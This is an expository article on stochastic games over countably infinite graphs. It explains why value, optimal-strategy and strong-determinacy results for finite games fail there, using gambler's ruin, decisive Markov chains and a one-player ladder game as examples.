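# Why determinacy results for finite stochastic games fail in countably infinite games

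## Stochastic games on graphs and what is true of the finite ones

A stochastic game is a contest between two players in which chance also plays a part. Here the game is played on a directed graph whose vertices are the states of the game. A token sits on one vertex and at each step moves along an edge to a next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have used them since, with computer scientists using them mainly to check programs that make random choices. The theory is very strong when the graph is finite, but many of its results become false when there are infinitely many states. This happens even if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable game), and even if one player only wants to bring the token to a particular state.

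### Plays, strategies and memory

One player, Maximizer, wants some event to happen, and the other, Minimizer, wants to prevent it. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to Maximizer, to Minimizer or to chance. The player who owns a state chooses which successor the token moves to, and at a chance state the successor is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Every state has at least one successor, so a play is an infinite sequence of states. The game is finitely branching if every state has finitely many successors. An infinite graph can be finitely branching, for example if its states are the integers and the successors of each integer are its two neighbours.

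In a concurrent game, a variant of this model, both players choose their actions at once, and the pair of actions determines the probability distribution of the next state. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a stochastic game with only one active player, and a Markov chain is a stochastic game with no active player.

A player's strategy assigns a successor, or a probability distribution over successors, to every history (finite beginning of a play) that ends in one of that player's states. Once both players' strategies and the starting state are fixed, the probability of any finite history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities to events that concern the whole infinite play.

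Strategies differ in how much of the play's history they use. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. It is deterministic (MD) if it makes the same move on every visit to a state, and randomized (MR) if it draws its move from the same distribution on every visit. A finite-memory strategy also uses a memory with finitely many settings, which it updates during play. A Markov strategy depends on the current state and the number of steps taken. Its step counter is a form of infinite memory because it has infinitely many possible values, but it advances in the same way whatever the players do. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes public memory, which the opponent can see, from private memory, which she cannot. The distinction matters when memory updates are random, since an opponent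 who knows a deterministic update rule can work out the current setting.

The simplest objectives concern visits to a target, which is a given state or set of states. Maximizer's objective is reachability, to visit the target at least once. Minimizer has the opposite objective, safety, which is never to visit it, so Minimizer wins a play that goes on forever without reaching the target. A Büchi objective requires infinitely many visits to a given set of states, and its opposite, co-Büchi, allows only finitely many. Negative results about reachability carry over to Büchi objectives, because if the token can never leave the target, visiting it once means visiting it infinitely often.

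### Value, and two senses of "determined"

Fix an objective and a starting state, and write P(σ, π) for the probability of the objective when Maximizer plays σ and Minimizer plays π. What σ guarantees is the infimum of P(σ, π) over all replies π. Maximizer would like to make this guarantee as large as possible, and Minimizer has the mirror-image problem. Always

sup over σ of inf over π of P(σ, π) ≤ inf over π of sup over σ of P(σ, π),

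because no guarantee of Maximizer's can exceed a cap that Minimizer can enforce. If the two sides are equal, the common number is the value of the state. A game is weakly determined if every state has a value.

For every ε > 0, the definition gives each player an ε-optimal strategy, which guarantees the value to within ε. An optimal strategy guarantees the value exactly, but it may not exist, because a supremum need not be a maximum. A strategy is uniformly ε-optimal if it is ε-optimal from every starting state. A strategy for Maximizer is almost-surely winning if it achieves the objective with probability 1 against every opposing strategy, and a state is almost-surely winning if Maximizer has such a strategy from it.

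Strong determinacy concerns a threshold c. Maximizer wants the probability to be at least c (or, in the strict version, more than c), and Minimizer wants to prevent this. The game is strongly determined for that threshold if, from every state, one of the two players has a single strategy that achieves her goal against every strategy of the other. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) discuss both weak and strong determinacy in *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2010) point out in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games* that weak determinacy already settles every threshold except the value. If c is below the value, Maximizer can keep the probability above c with an ε-optimal strategy for small enough ε. If c is above the value, Minimizer has a strategy that keeps the probability below c.

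The remaining case is c equal to the value. For "at least c", Maximizer wins exactly when he has an optimal strategy, and Minimizer wins if she has a single strategy that keeps every Maximizer strategy strictly below the value. The definition of value does not guarantee that either player has such a strategy.

### The Bellman equations

Write v(s) for the value of reaching the target from s. These numbers satisfy one condition at each state:

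- v(s) = 1 if s is in the target;
- v(s) is the maximum of v over the successors of s if s belongs to Maximizer;
- v(s) is the minimum of v over the successors if s belongs to Minimizer;
- v(s) is the average of v over the successors, weighted by their probabilities, if s belongs to chance.

These are the Bellman equations. If a player has infinitely many successors to choose from, a supremum or infimum replaces the maximum or minimum. The values solve these equations, but the equations can have other solutions, even in a very small game.

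Let a belong to Maximizer and b to Minimizer. At a, Maximizer can gamble, which brings the token to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a losing state that it never leaves, or he can move to b. At b, Minimizer can send the token back to a, or she can allow a better gamble, one that succeeds with probability 3/4. With x for the number at a and y for the number at b, the equations are

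x = max(1/2, y) and y = min(x, 3/4).

The second gives y ≤ 3/4. If y were smaller than x, then y would be 3/4 and x would be 1/2, which contradicts y < x. So x = y, and any common value from 1/2 to 3/4 works.

The value is the smallest of these solutions, 1/2 at both states. Maximizer can guarantee 1/2 by gambling at once. Minimizer can hold Maximizer to 1/2 by returning the token to a every time, because Maximizer can then reach the target only by gambling at a, which succeeds half the time.

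In general, the values of a reachability game are the least solution of its Bellman equations, meaning the one that is smallest at every state simultaneously. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) state this for finite games in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, and Brázdil and colleagues prove it for all countable turn-based games. A least solution exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because raising the numbers on the right-hand sides of the equations never lowers the results.

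In the example, we can find the least solution by starting from zero and applying the right-hand sides repeatedly, which gives (0, 0), then (1/2, 0), then (1/2, 1/2), where the numbers stop changing. Each round adds only successes that come within a few more steps, so a success that play postpones forever never counts. Starting from one instead gives (1, 1), then (1, 3/4), then (3/4, 3/4), the greatest solution. This is the value of a different game, in which Maximizer only has to avoid the losing state and therefore also wins if play moves between a and b forever.

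The same example shows that Maximizer can be sure to miss the target even if each of his moves preserves the value. Both a and b have value 1/2, so moving from a to b preserves it. But if Maximizer makes this move on every visit to a and Minimizer always sends the token back, the play loops forever and Maximizer reaches the target with probability 0. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2020) notes that, for the same reason, a program that reads a deterministic strategy off the values must also make sure that Maximizer does not get stuck in a cycle.

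Minimizer does not have this problem, because she wins if play never reaches the target. Suppose she always moves to a successor of least value. Then the expected value of the token's position never rises, because her moves keep it level, chance keeps it level on average, and Maximizer cannot move to a state of higher value than his current one. If the token stays at the target, which has value 1, once it gets there, then the probability that it arrives within n steps is at most the expected value after n steps, which is at most the value at the start. This holds for every n, so her strategy is optimal. The argument requires only that a successor of least value exists whenever she moves.

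### What holds when the graph is finite

In *The complexity of stochastic games*, Condon (1992) studied finite turn-based reachability games under the name simple stochastic games. Every state in such a game has a value, and each player has an MD strategy that is optimal from every starting state. The game is also strongly determined at every threshold. If the edge probabilities are rational, so are the values.

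Optimal strategies exist in finite games because a finite graph has only finitely many memoryless deterministic (MD) strategies, so one of them must be the best. This argument also requires that MD strategies do as well as strategies with memory, which can be proved by adding a small probability that the game stops at each step.

A leaky game is a game modified so that, before each move, it ends with some small probability β in a loss for Maximizer. Etessami and colleagues use this modified game to compute values. It stops with probability 1 whatever the players do, and its Bellman equations have exactly one solution. A player who always moves to a best successor plays optimally, since no loop can go on forever, and this strategy is MD. Condon assumed that the games stopped in this way, so the question of several solutions did not arise.

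In the example, a leak at a and b turns the equations into x = (1 − β)·max(1/2, y) and y = (1 − β)·min(x, 3/4). The only solution is x = (1 − β)/2 and y = (1 − β)²/2. At a the immediate gamble is now strictly better than moving to b, so the leak breaks the tie in the original equations in favor of the correct choice.

Let β tend to zero along a sequence. Each leaky game has a pair of optimal MD strategies, one for each player. There are only finitely many such pairs, so some pair (σ, τ) is optimal for infinitely many β in the sequence. In the original game, σ guarantees at least as much as in any of those leaky games, because the leak can only hurt Maximizer. Against τ, Maximizer cannot do better than the limit of the leaky values, because for any fixed pair of strategies the effect of the leak vanishes as β goes to zero. This limit is therefore the value of the original game, and σ and τ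 are optimal from every state. With infinitely many states there can be infinitely many MD strategies, so there may be no pair that is optimal for infinitely many β.

Strong determinacy follows because both players have optimal strategies. Only the threshold equal to the value was in doubt, and these strategies settle it, since Maximizer's secures "at least the value" and Minimizer's prevents "more than the value". In the example, Maximizer wins for "at least 1/2" and Minimizer wins for "more than 1/2". The values are rational because a pair of optimal MD strategies turns the game into a finite Markov chain, whose probabilities of reaching the target solve a finite system of linear equations with rational coefficients. A finite game also has only finitely many values, so it has a smallest positive value unless all are zero, whereas an infinite chain may have positive values but no smallest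 one.

MD strategies also help with computation. Condon showed that the problem of deciding whether Maximizer can win with probability greater than 1/2 is in both NP and co-NP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. An optimal MD strategy is such a proof because it lists just one move per state, and fixing it leaves a game with a single active player, which is easy to solve.

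Kučera (2011), in *Stochastic Pushdown Games*, gives an example of an infinite game whose value is irrational even though its probabilities are rational. A token on the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... starts at 1 and moves down by one or up by two, each with probability 1/2. Let x be the probability that it ever reaches 0. If the first step takes the token to 3, it must then descend one level three times, each with probability x, so x = 1/2 + x³/2. The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The value is again the smaller solution, which is irrational.

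The finite theorem extends beyond reachability to parity objectives, in which each state carries a whole number, its priority, and Maximizer wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The Büchi objective assigns priority 2 to the target and 1 elsewhere, and co-Büchi assigns priority 1 to the states to avoid and 0 elsewhere. Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger (2004), in *Quantitative stochastic parity games*, proved that in every finite turn-based game with a parity objective, both players have optimal MD strategies and the values are rational. Zielonka, in *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games*, gave a more elementary proof, by induction on the number of moves open to one of the players, and warned that the result does not carry over to infinite state spaces. Even with one player and a Büchi objective, there are infinite games in which every ε-optimal strategy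 needs memory.

It matters that the players take turns. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) discusses the snowball game, a finite concurrent game due to Kumar and Shiau. Maximizer hides behind a bush and wants to get home, and Minimizer has one snowball. In each round, he chooses to hide or run, and at the same time she chooses to wait or throw. If he runs as she throws, she hits him and he loses. If he runs while she waits, or hides while she throws, he gets home. If he hides and she waits, they play another round.

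If he runs with probability ε in each round and she throws with probability x, his chance of getting home is 1 − xε/(ε + x(1 − ε)), which is never less than 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If he never runs, she never throws and he stays behind the bush forever. If he runs with positive probability in some round, she can save her snowball for that round. Optimal strategies can therefore fail to exist in a finite game when the players move simultaneously, whereas in turn-based games this requires infinitely many states.

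### Values exist in countable games too

Values still exist in games with infinitely many states, although none of the argument for finite games carries over. In 1998 Donald Martin proved that stochastic games with finitely many choices at each state have values for every Borel objective. Borel objectives are those built by complements and countable unions from events decided in finitely many steps, and they include reachability, Büchi and practically any objective that arises naturally. Maitra and Sudderth (1998), in *Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs*, proved a version with arbitrary sets of states and choices, in a setting where probabilities need only add up over finitely many events at a time. Every countable turn-based game is therefore weakly determined, whether or not it is finitely branching, as Kiefer and colleagues note in their 2017 paper.

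Under ordinary probability, a concurrent game may not be determined unless there is some condition on the players' choices. Suppose both players name a whole number at the same time, and Maximizer wins if his is larger. Against any random way of naming numbers, the opponent can pick a number large enough to win almost certainly, so neither player can guarantee any positive chance of winning. It is enough that at every state at least one player has finitely many choices. Turn-based games always satisfy this, because the player who does not own the state has nothing to choose.

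Martin's theorem is hard to prove, and Maitra and Sudderth remark in an exposition of it that the proof does not show how to find the value. For reachability, Brázdil and colleagues give an elementary argument that does identify it. Let m be the least solution of the Bellman equations. For each state, take the supremum of the probabilities of reaching the target that Maximizer can guarantee. These suprema also solve the equations, so they are at least m everywhere. Minimizer, for her part, can fix any ε > 0 and play so that her nth move raises m by at most ε/2ⁿ, even where the infimum over her successors is not attained. These increases add up to at most ε, so by the earlier expected-value argument Maximizer reaches the target with probability at most m + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the value of the game is m.

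In a finitely branching game, Minimizer can set all the errors to zero, which gives her an MD strategy that is optimal from every starting state. With infinite branching, the error she allows shrinks with each step, so the strategy in this proof has to count steps. For Maximizer, the theorem gives only an ε-optimal strategy for each ε, and it does not guarantee that this strategy is memoryless or that an optimal one exists.

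Countably infinite games still have a value, but good strategies may no longer have a simple form, and strong determinacy can fail. It can fail only at the threshold equal to the value. Brázdil and colleagues give an example, a reachability game with a state of value 1/2 from which neither player can secure that threshold.

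## Gambler's ruin: a chain with no smallest positive value

The standard example of a countable game with no smallest positive value is gambler's ruin. A gambler bets one coin at a time, winning a coin with probability 0.6 and losing one with probability 0.4, and stops when he has none left. The state is the number of coins he holds, and the target is state 0, ruin. Nobody makes any choices, so the game is a Markov chain, and the value of a state is the probability of reaching the target from it. Kiefer and colleagues use this chain, with the same odds, to explain why standard proofs about finite games do not carry over to infinite ones.

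### The probability of ruin

Write h(i) for the probability of ruin from a stake of i coins. Then h(0) = 1, and looking one bet ahead gives

h(i) = 0.6·h(i+1) + 0.4·h(i−1) for i ≥ 1.

These are the Bellman equations of the chain. Because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, they rearrange to

0.6·(h(i) − h(i+1)) = 0.4·(h(i−1) − h(i)),

so each drop in h is 2/3 of the drop before it. Adding up the first i drops gives

h(i) = 1 − c·(1 − (2/3)^i),

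where c is three times the first drop. For every c from 0 to 1 these numbers are probabilities and solve the equations. In a finite chain, a condition at the far end would determine c. Here, as Cameron notes in *Markov Chains* (2022), there is only one boundary condition, and the rest has to come from the fact that the true probabilities are the least solution. The least solution has c = 1, so the probability of ruin is (2/3)^i.

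The probability of ruin is 0.667 from one coin, 0.132 from five, 0.017 from ten and 0.0003 from twenty. Ruin is possible from every stake and certain only from 0, and its probability gets arbitrarily close to 0 as the stake grows.

Setting c = 0 gives the constant 1, which solves the equations but equals the true probability of ruin at only one state. Cameron's proof that the true probabilities are the least solution also explains where the other solutions come from. Applying the equations n times to any solution x shows that x(i) is the probability of ruin within n bets plus a remainder. The remainder is the average of x over the gambler's stake after n bets, with plays that have already ended counted as 0. It is never negative, so x(i) is at least the probability of ruin within n bets for every n, and hence at least the probability of ruin. For the constant 1, the remainder is the probability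 that the gambler is still betting after n bets. This would tend to 0 in a finite chain where ruin is always possible, but here it tends to 1 − (2/3)^i. The solution with parameter c is the expected payoff to the gambler's opponent if ruin pays 1 and a play that goes on forever pays 1 − c.

### Why this cannot happen in a finite game

In a Markov chain with n states and smallest positive transition probability p, if any path leads from a state to the target, the shortest one visits no state twice. It therefore has at most n − 1 steps, and the chain follows it with probability at least p^(n−1), so every positive value is at least p^(n−1). This bound is a fixed positive number for each chain, though it can be very small. For example, if reaching the target requires a fair coin to land heads twenty times in a row and any tail loses, the value is about one in a million.

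Suppose that all n values are positive. From any state, the token reaches the target within n − 1 steps with probability at least α = p^(n−1). The probability of missing the target in k successive blocks of n − 1 steps is at most (1 − α)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows, so every value is 1. The same is true of a finite turn-based game, because fixing optimal MD strategies for both players leaves a finite chain whose probabilities of reaching the target are the values of the game.

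In gambler's ruin, all the values are positive, and all but one are below 1. The first step of the proof holds because i losses in a row lead from i coins to ruin with positive probability 0.4^i. The proof fails where it requires a single α that works for every state, because the infimum of 0.4^i over all i is 0.

The gambler does risk ruin again and again, but the risk shrinks as he gets richer. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the probability of getting from i coins to N without going broke, which for these odds is

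(1 − (2/3)^i) / (1 − (2/3)^N).

Let the gambler start with one coin, and count one try for each new record stake m, lasting until he either reaches m + 1 or goes broke. By Sigman's formula with N = m + 1, the try ends in ruin with probability 0.4 for m = 1, about 0.21 for m = 2, about 0.12 for m = 3 and less than 0.006 for m = 10. His chance of surviving every try is

3/5 × 15/19 × 57/65 × ... = 1/3,

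because each denominator in Sigman's formula cancels the next numerator. With a fixed risk per try this product would be 0.

### Cutting the chain off at N

One way to study an infinite game is through larger and larger finite pieces of it, but we must choose what happens at the edge of each piece. Suppose the gambler can never hold more than N coins. With a reflecting edge, he goes back to N − 1 whenever he reaches N. With an absorbing edge, the game ends when he reaches N, and he keeps his money.

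With a reflecting edge the chain is finite and ruin is possible from every state, so ruin is certain for every N. With an absorbing edge, Sigman's formula gives a ruin probability of

((2/3)^i − (2/3)^N) / (1 − (2/3)^N),

which tends to (2/3)^i as N grows. For a gambler who starts with one coin the figures are as follows.

| N | Reflecting edge: probability of ruin | Reflecting edge: average number of bets until ruin | Absorbing edge: probability of ruin |
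|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.4000 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.6161 |
| 10 | 1 | 226 | 0.6608 |
| 20 | 1 | 13,296 | 0.6666 |

Ruin takes 6·1.5^(N−1) − 5 bets on average, or about two and a half billion when N = 50. Ruin is still certain, but in about a third of plays it comes only after the gambler has become rich and been sent back from the upper boundary many times. Without that boundary, he would never go broke in those plays.

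All three chains behave identically during any fixed number of bets if N is too large for the gambler to reach in that time. They differ because the order of two limits matters. The limit is 1 if the number of bets goes to infinity before N does, and (2/3)^i if N goes to infinity first. So a statement that is true of every finite piece of a game can still be false of the whole game.

In games with players, counting the edge as a loss for Maximizer gives lower bounds on the value. If every state has finitely many successors, the values of the finite pieces then rise to the value of the whole game, because iterating the Bellman equations from zero converges to the least solution, and n rounds of iteration involve only states within n steps of the start. Counting the edge as a win for Maximizer gives upper bounds, but these may stay too high. In gambler's ruin they equal 1 for every N, because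 the gambler is certain to reach either 0 or N.

Without good upper bounds, it is impossible to tell how close the computed lower bounds are to the true value. Kučera reports a result of this kind for pushdown games, which are infinite games generated by a finite list of rules for changing the top of a stack. No algorithm can approximate the values of all such games to within any fixed error smaller than 1/2, even if Maximizer is the only player.

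The probability of ruin has a good upper bound, because a gambler with N coins goes broke with probability only (2/3)^N. Cutting the chain off at 18 coins therefore gives every ruin probability to within 0.001. Finkel, Haddad and Ye (2023) generalize this method in *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models*. They call a chain divergent if, for any desired precision, finitely many states remain after discarding states that the chain is unlikely to reach or from which it is unlikely to reach the target. The method needs computable bounds on these probabilities in advance, but it does not need an algorithm that decides whether the target is reachable.

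### Rational odds and irrational values

Kučera's walk moves down by one or up by two with equal probability, so it also drifts away from its target, by half a step per move on average. Its value from 1 is (√5 − 1)/2. From i it has to descend one level i times, so its value is the ith power of this number. These powers approach zero, so again there is no smallest positive value.

The value of Kučera's walk came from the equation x = 1/2 + x³/2. The same reasoning gives x = 0.4 + 0.6x² for a gambler with one coin, since after a win he has two coins to lose. The solutions of the gambler's equation are 1 and 2/3. The number 1 solves both equations because the constant 1 solves the Bellman equations of any Markov chain. Dividing out the factor x − 1 reduces the gambler's quadratic to a linear equation with rational coefficients, whose solution must be rational, and Kučera's cubic to x² + x −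 1 = 0, whose solutions are irrational.

Every finite piece of Kučera's walk has a rational value, so it can only approximate the full walk's irrational value of about 0.618. Starting from x = 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the cubic gives 1/2, 9/16, then about 0.589 and 0.602, rising towards that value.

If the odds may vary with the stake, the value need not solve any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Cameron derives a general formula for the probability of ruin in such chains. Let γ(0) = 1, and for j ≥ 1 let γ(j) be the product of the ratios of the probability of losing to the probability of winning at stakes 1 to j. If the sum of all the γ(j) is infinite, ruin is certain. Otherwise, the probability of ruin from i coins is the sum of γ(j) over j ≥ i, divided by the sum over all j ≥ 0.

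Suppose that the odds of winning are (i+1)² to i² when the gambler has i coins. Every transition probability is then rational. Since γ(j) = 1/(j+1)² and these numbers add up to π²/6, the probability of ruin from one coin is 1 − 6/π², or about 0.39.

### Decisive Markov chains

Some infinite chains behave like finite ones, and many of these share a property that Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr identified in *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007). A state is dead if no path leads from it to the target. A Markov chain is decisive for a given target if, from every state, the token reaches either the target or a dead state with probability 1.

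Every finite chain is decisive. From any state that is not dead, the token reaches the target within n − 1 steps with probability at least p^(n−1), so by the argument about repeated tries, it has probability 0 of avoiding both the target and the dead states forever. Gambler's ruin with a 0.6 chance of winning and ruin as the target is not decisive, because it has no dead states and a gambler with one coin avoids ruin forever with probability 1/3. Whether a chain is decisive also depends on the target. The same chain is decisive if the target is to hold at least one coin, because 0 is then dead and every other state is in the target.

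In a decisive chain, the graph alone determines whether the token reaches the target with probability 1. It does so exactly when no path leads to a dead state without passing through the target first. This test fails for gambler's ruin. The graph is the same for every chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1, and it has no dead states, so by this test ruin is always certain. In fact, it is certain only if the chance of winning is at most 1/2. If the odds vary with the number of coins, ruin can be certain even when every bet favors the gambler. Suppose the odds of winning at i coins are i + 1 to i. The γ(j) in Cameron's formula are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite, so he goes broke with probability 1.

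Decisiveness also lets us compute probabilities by listing paths. Abdulla and colleagues use Iyer and Narasimha's method, which explores all paths from the starting state in order of length and keeps two totals. "Yes" is the probability of the paths that have reached the target, and "No" is the probability of those that have reached a dead state. The true value always lies between Yes and 1 − No, so the method stops once Yes + No is at least 1 − ε. In a decisive chain this sum tends to 1, so the method always stops. For a gambler with one coin, Yes tends to 2/3 and No stays at 0, so the method never stops for any ε below 1/3.

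*Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad, 2024) proves that this method stops if and only if the chain is decisive. The same condition applies to simulation, which estimates the value by running the chain many times and counting successes. Each run must continue until it reaches the target or a dead state, and a third of the runs that start with one coin never do.

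Their remedy is to simulate a different chain that is decisive and to correct for the change by weighting the runs, a technique called importance sampling. In gambler's ruin, we can swap the odds so that the gambler wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.6. Each run then ends in ruin with probability 1. A run from i coins to 0 contains exactly i more losses than wins, so it is (2/3)^i times as likely under the original odds as under the swapped ones. If each run is given weight (2/3)^i, a single run gives the exact probability of ruin under the original odds. This also proves the formula for ruin a second way. In general the weights vary from run to run, and Barbot and colleagues give conditions under which the estimate still has a valid margin of error. In their experiments, simulation was usually several orders of magnitude faster than listing paths, although it gives the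 answer only with high confidence, not certainty.

Abdulla and colleagues give two conditions, each sufficient to make a chain decisive. The first is that, from every state, the token reaches some fixed finite set of states with probability 1. The token then keeps returning to this set, and because the set is finite, there is a smallest probability of reaching the target among its states that are not dead. The second is that the probability of reaching the target is at least α from every state that is not dead, for a single α > 0. Both conditions guarantee a fixed positive minimum for this probability, which gambler's ruin lacks.

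Many models of computer systems satisfy one of these conditions. In a lossy channel system, programs exchange messages through queues of unlimited length, and each waiting message has a fixed chance of being lost at each step. Long queues therefore tend to shrink, and the system keeps returning to a finite set of states. In a probabilistic vector addition system, a program changes several counters that cannot go below zero. If raising the counters never takes a state out of the target set, a common α exists. Ruin is not such a target, because it requires a counter to be exactly 0.

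Finkel et al. showed in *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models* (2023) that no algorithm can decide whether a chain is decisive for probabilistic programs with several counters that they can test for zero. An algorithm does exist for a class of programs with only one counter, even when the probabilities depend on the counter through polynomials. Their divergence property covers some of the chains that are not decisive. In gambler's ruin with constant odds, the chain is divergent but not decisive if the chance of winning a bet is above 1/2, and decisive but not divergent otherwise.

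Decisiveness guarantees that listing paths will eventually be enough, but it gives no bound on how long the paths must be. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026) study this length in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*. A chain is decisive exactly when, for every starting state and every ε > 0, there is a number of steps after which the token has reached the target or a dead state with probability at least 1 − ε. In gambler's ruin with fair odds, such a number exists for each stake, but no number works for all stakes, because losing i coins takes at least i bets. Faure and colleagues prove that, for each ε, one number works for all starting states exactly when there are a fixed length ℓ and a fixed chance δ > 0 such that, from every state, the token reaches the target or a dead state within ℓ steps with probability at least δ. The required number of steps then grows at most in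 proportion to log(1/ε), as it does in a finite chain. For lossy channel systems, the required number also depends on the starting state, but the paper gives a formula that bounds it before any exploration begins.

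## A one-player game with value one and no optimal strategy

A countable game can have a value that no strategy attains, even if only one player makes choices. The usual example is a ladder, an infinite sequence of states (rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on) that all belong to Maximizer. At each rung he can climb to the next or leave. If he leaves at rung i, a chance move takes the token to the target with probability 1 − 2^(−i), and otherwise to a losing state that it never leaves. Minimizer owns no states, so the game is an MDP.

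Maximizer reaches the target with probability 1/2 if he leaves at rung 1, about 0.97 at rung 5 and about 0.999 at rung 10. These probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1, so every rung has value 1. But each is below 1, and if he climbs forever he never reaches the target.

Neither memory nor randomization helps. Only one path leads from rung 1 to rung i, so knowing the history is no better than knowing the rung. Now take any strategy, randomized or not. Let q(i) be the probability that Maximizer leaves at rung i, and q(∞) the probability that he climbs forever. He reaches the target with probability equal to the sum of q(i)·(1 − 2^(−i)) over all i, which falls short of 1 by

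q(∞) + q(1)/2 + q(2)/4 + q(3)/8 + ...

q(i) and q(∞) add to 1, so at least one of them is positive, which makes the shortfall positive. For example, if he leaves with the same probability p > 0 at every rung, he succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p). This tends to 1 as p tends to 0, but at p = 0 he never leaves, so he succeeds with probability 0.

The ladder is still strongly determined. Every Maximizer strategy reaches the target with probability below 1, so Minimizer wins for the threshold "at least 1" without making a move. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (Brožek, 2011) uses the ladder to show that strong determinacy does not require both players to have optimal strategies.

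### Local and global optimality

A move by Maximizer is locally optimal if it preserves the value. Climbing preserves it because every rung has value 1, but leaving at rung i lowers it to 1 − 2^(−i). If Maximizer makes only locally optimal moves, he therefore climbs forever, which is his worst strategy.

We can see what goes wrong by following the expected value of the token's position, as in the earlier argument about Minimizer. In an MDP it starts at v(s) and falls only through Maximizer's moves. After n steps it is the probability that the token has already reached the target, plus a remainder that comes from plays still in progress. Letting n grow gives

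v(s) − P(target) = expected value lost through Maximizer's moves + limit of the remainder.

A strategy is optimal exactly when both terms on the right are zero. On the ladder, the loss is the sum of q(i)·2^(−i), and the limit of the remainder is q(∞), the probability that Maximizer never leaves. The loss is zero only if he never leaves, but then q(∞) = 1, so no strategy is optimal.

Minimizer has no such conflict, since value-preserving moves are always enough for her, as the first section showed.

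In the first section's small game with states a and b, Maximizer could also stall forever without lowering the value. But gambling at a preserved the value too, so he only had to choose the right one of two locally optimal moves, whereas every exit from the ladder lowers the value.

The proof for finite games breaks down where it picks one strategy from a finite list. Suppose the ladder leaks with probability β before each move, like the leaky games of the first section. Climbing from rung i to rung i + 1 is then worthwhile only if β < 1/(2^(i+1) − 1). Maximizer now has an optimal strategy, which is to leave at rung 6 if β is 0.01, at rung 9 if β is 0.001 and at rung 19 if β is one in a million. The finite proof requires one strategy that is optimal for infinitely many β in a sequence that tends to zero, but no such strategy exists here because the best rung keeps moving up as β shrinks.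 Similarly, if we remove all the rungs above some N, Maximizer's best plan is to leave at rung N, which changes with every N.

### Ladders with a finite description

Although its exit odds differ at every rung, the ladder arises from systems that have a short finite description and use only fair coins. A one-counter MDP has finitely many control states and a counter that changes by at most one per step, and it stops when the counter reaches 0. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2009) studies this model because the counter can represent the number of jobs in a queue or a gambler's wealth.

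A game of this kind needs only a counter and three control states. In the state "climb", Maximizer either adds one to the counter or switches to "flip". In "flip", a fair coin toss either takes one off the counter or switches the state to "win", where the counter runs down to 0. Maximizer's objective is to reach 0 in the state "win". If he starts flipping with the counter at i, he gets up to i tosses and needs only one of them to switch to "win", so he succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−i). Every state in the resulting infinite graph has at most two successors.

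Here Maximizer must bring the counter to 0 in a particular control state. Brázdil and colleagues show in the 2009 paper that deciding whether he can do this with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also give an exponential-time algorithm. If Maximizer only needs the counter to reach 0, in any control state, he has an optimal strategy wherever the value is 1, and this strategy can ignore the counter.

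When the value is below 1, the player may lack an optimal strategy even for this simpler objective. An example of Brožek's amounts to gambler's ruin with a gambler who wants to go broke. On each bet, he wins a coin with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. As long as he has any coins, he may instead stop betting and toss a fair coin once. He goes broke if it lands heads and stays rich forever if it lands tails.

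Suppose he starts with one coin. If he never settles, he goes broke with probability 1/2, and if he settles at once the probability is also 1/2. He does better by betting until he is broke or holds N coins, and settling if he reaches N. This gives 2/3 for N = 2, about 0.742 for N = 5 and about 0.7498 for N = 10, approaching 3/4 as N grows. From i coins the value is 1/2 + 2^(−(i+1)). Settling yields only 1/2, which falls short of the value by 2^(−(i+1)), a gap that shrinks as he gets richer but never reaches zero. Never settling yields only 2^(−i). Again, he should always delay settling, even though he must settle at some point.

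Kučera states that Maximizer may also lack an optimal strategy in stateless pushdown MDPs, where the possible moves depend only on the top stack symbol. A ladder can be built by placing a symbol C on top of i copies of a symbol I. Maximizer can either insert another I beneath C or remove C. After he removes C, a fair coin toss either turns the top I into the target symbol or removes it, in which case the toss is repeated with the next I. He loses if the stack becomes empty. If his objective is instead to empty the stack, he has an optimal strategy that depends only on the top symbol, and both players have such strategies when Minimizer takes part.

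### Coming within ε of the value

Maximizer can always come within any ε of the value. In a finitely branching game, he can do so in bounded time, as Brázdil and colleagues prove in their paper on pushdown games. For every state s of such a game and every ε > 0, there are a number n and a Maximizer strategy that reaches the target within n steps with probability greater than v(s) − ε, whatever Minimizer does.

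The proof uses the n-step value vₙ(s), which is the value of the game from s when Maximizer must reach the target within n steps. Then v₀ is 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and applying the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations to vₙ gives vₙ₊₁. Working backwards from the last step, we find a strategy that guarantees vₙ(s) exactly. As n grows, vₙ(s) never decreases and never exceeds v(s), so it has a limit w(s) ≤ v(s). If w solves the Bellman equations, then w ≥ v because v is the least solution. So w = v, and vₙ(s) comes within ε of v(s) for some n.

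It remains to check that w solves the equations:

- At a chance state, the limit of the averages is the average of the limits.
- At a Maximizer state, both the limit over n and the maximum over successors are suprema, and it does not matter which we take first.
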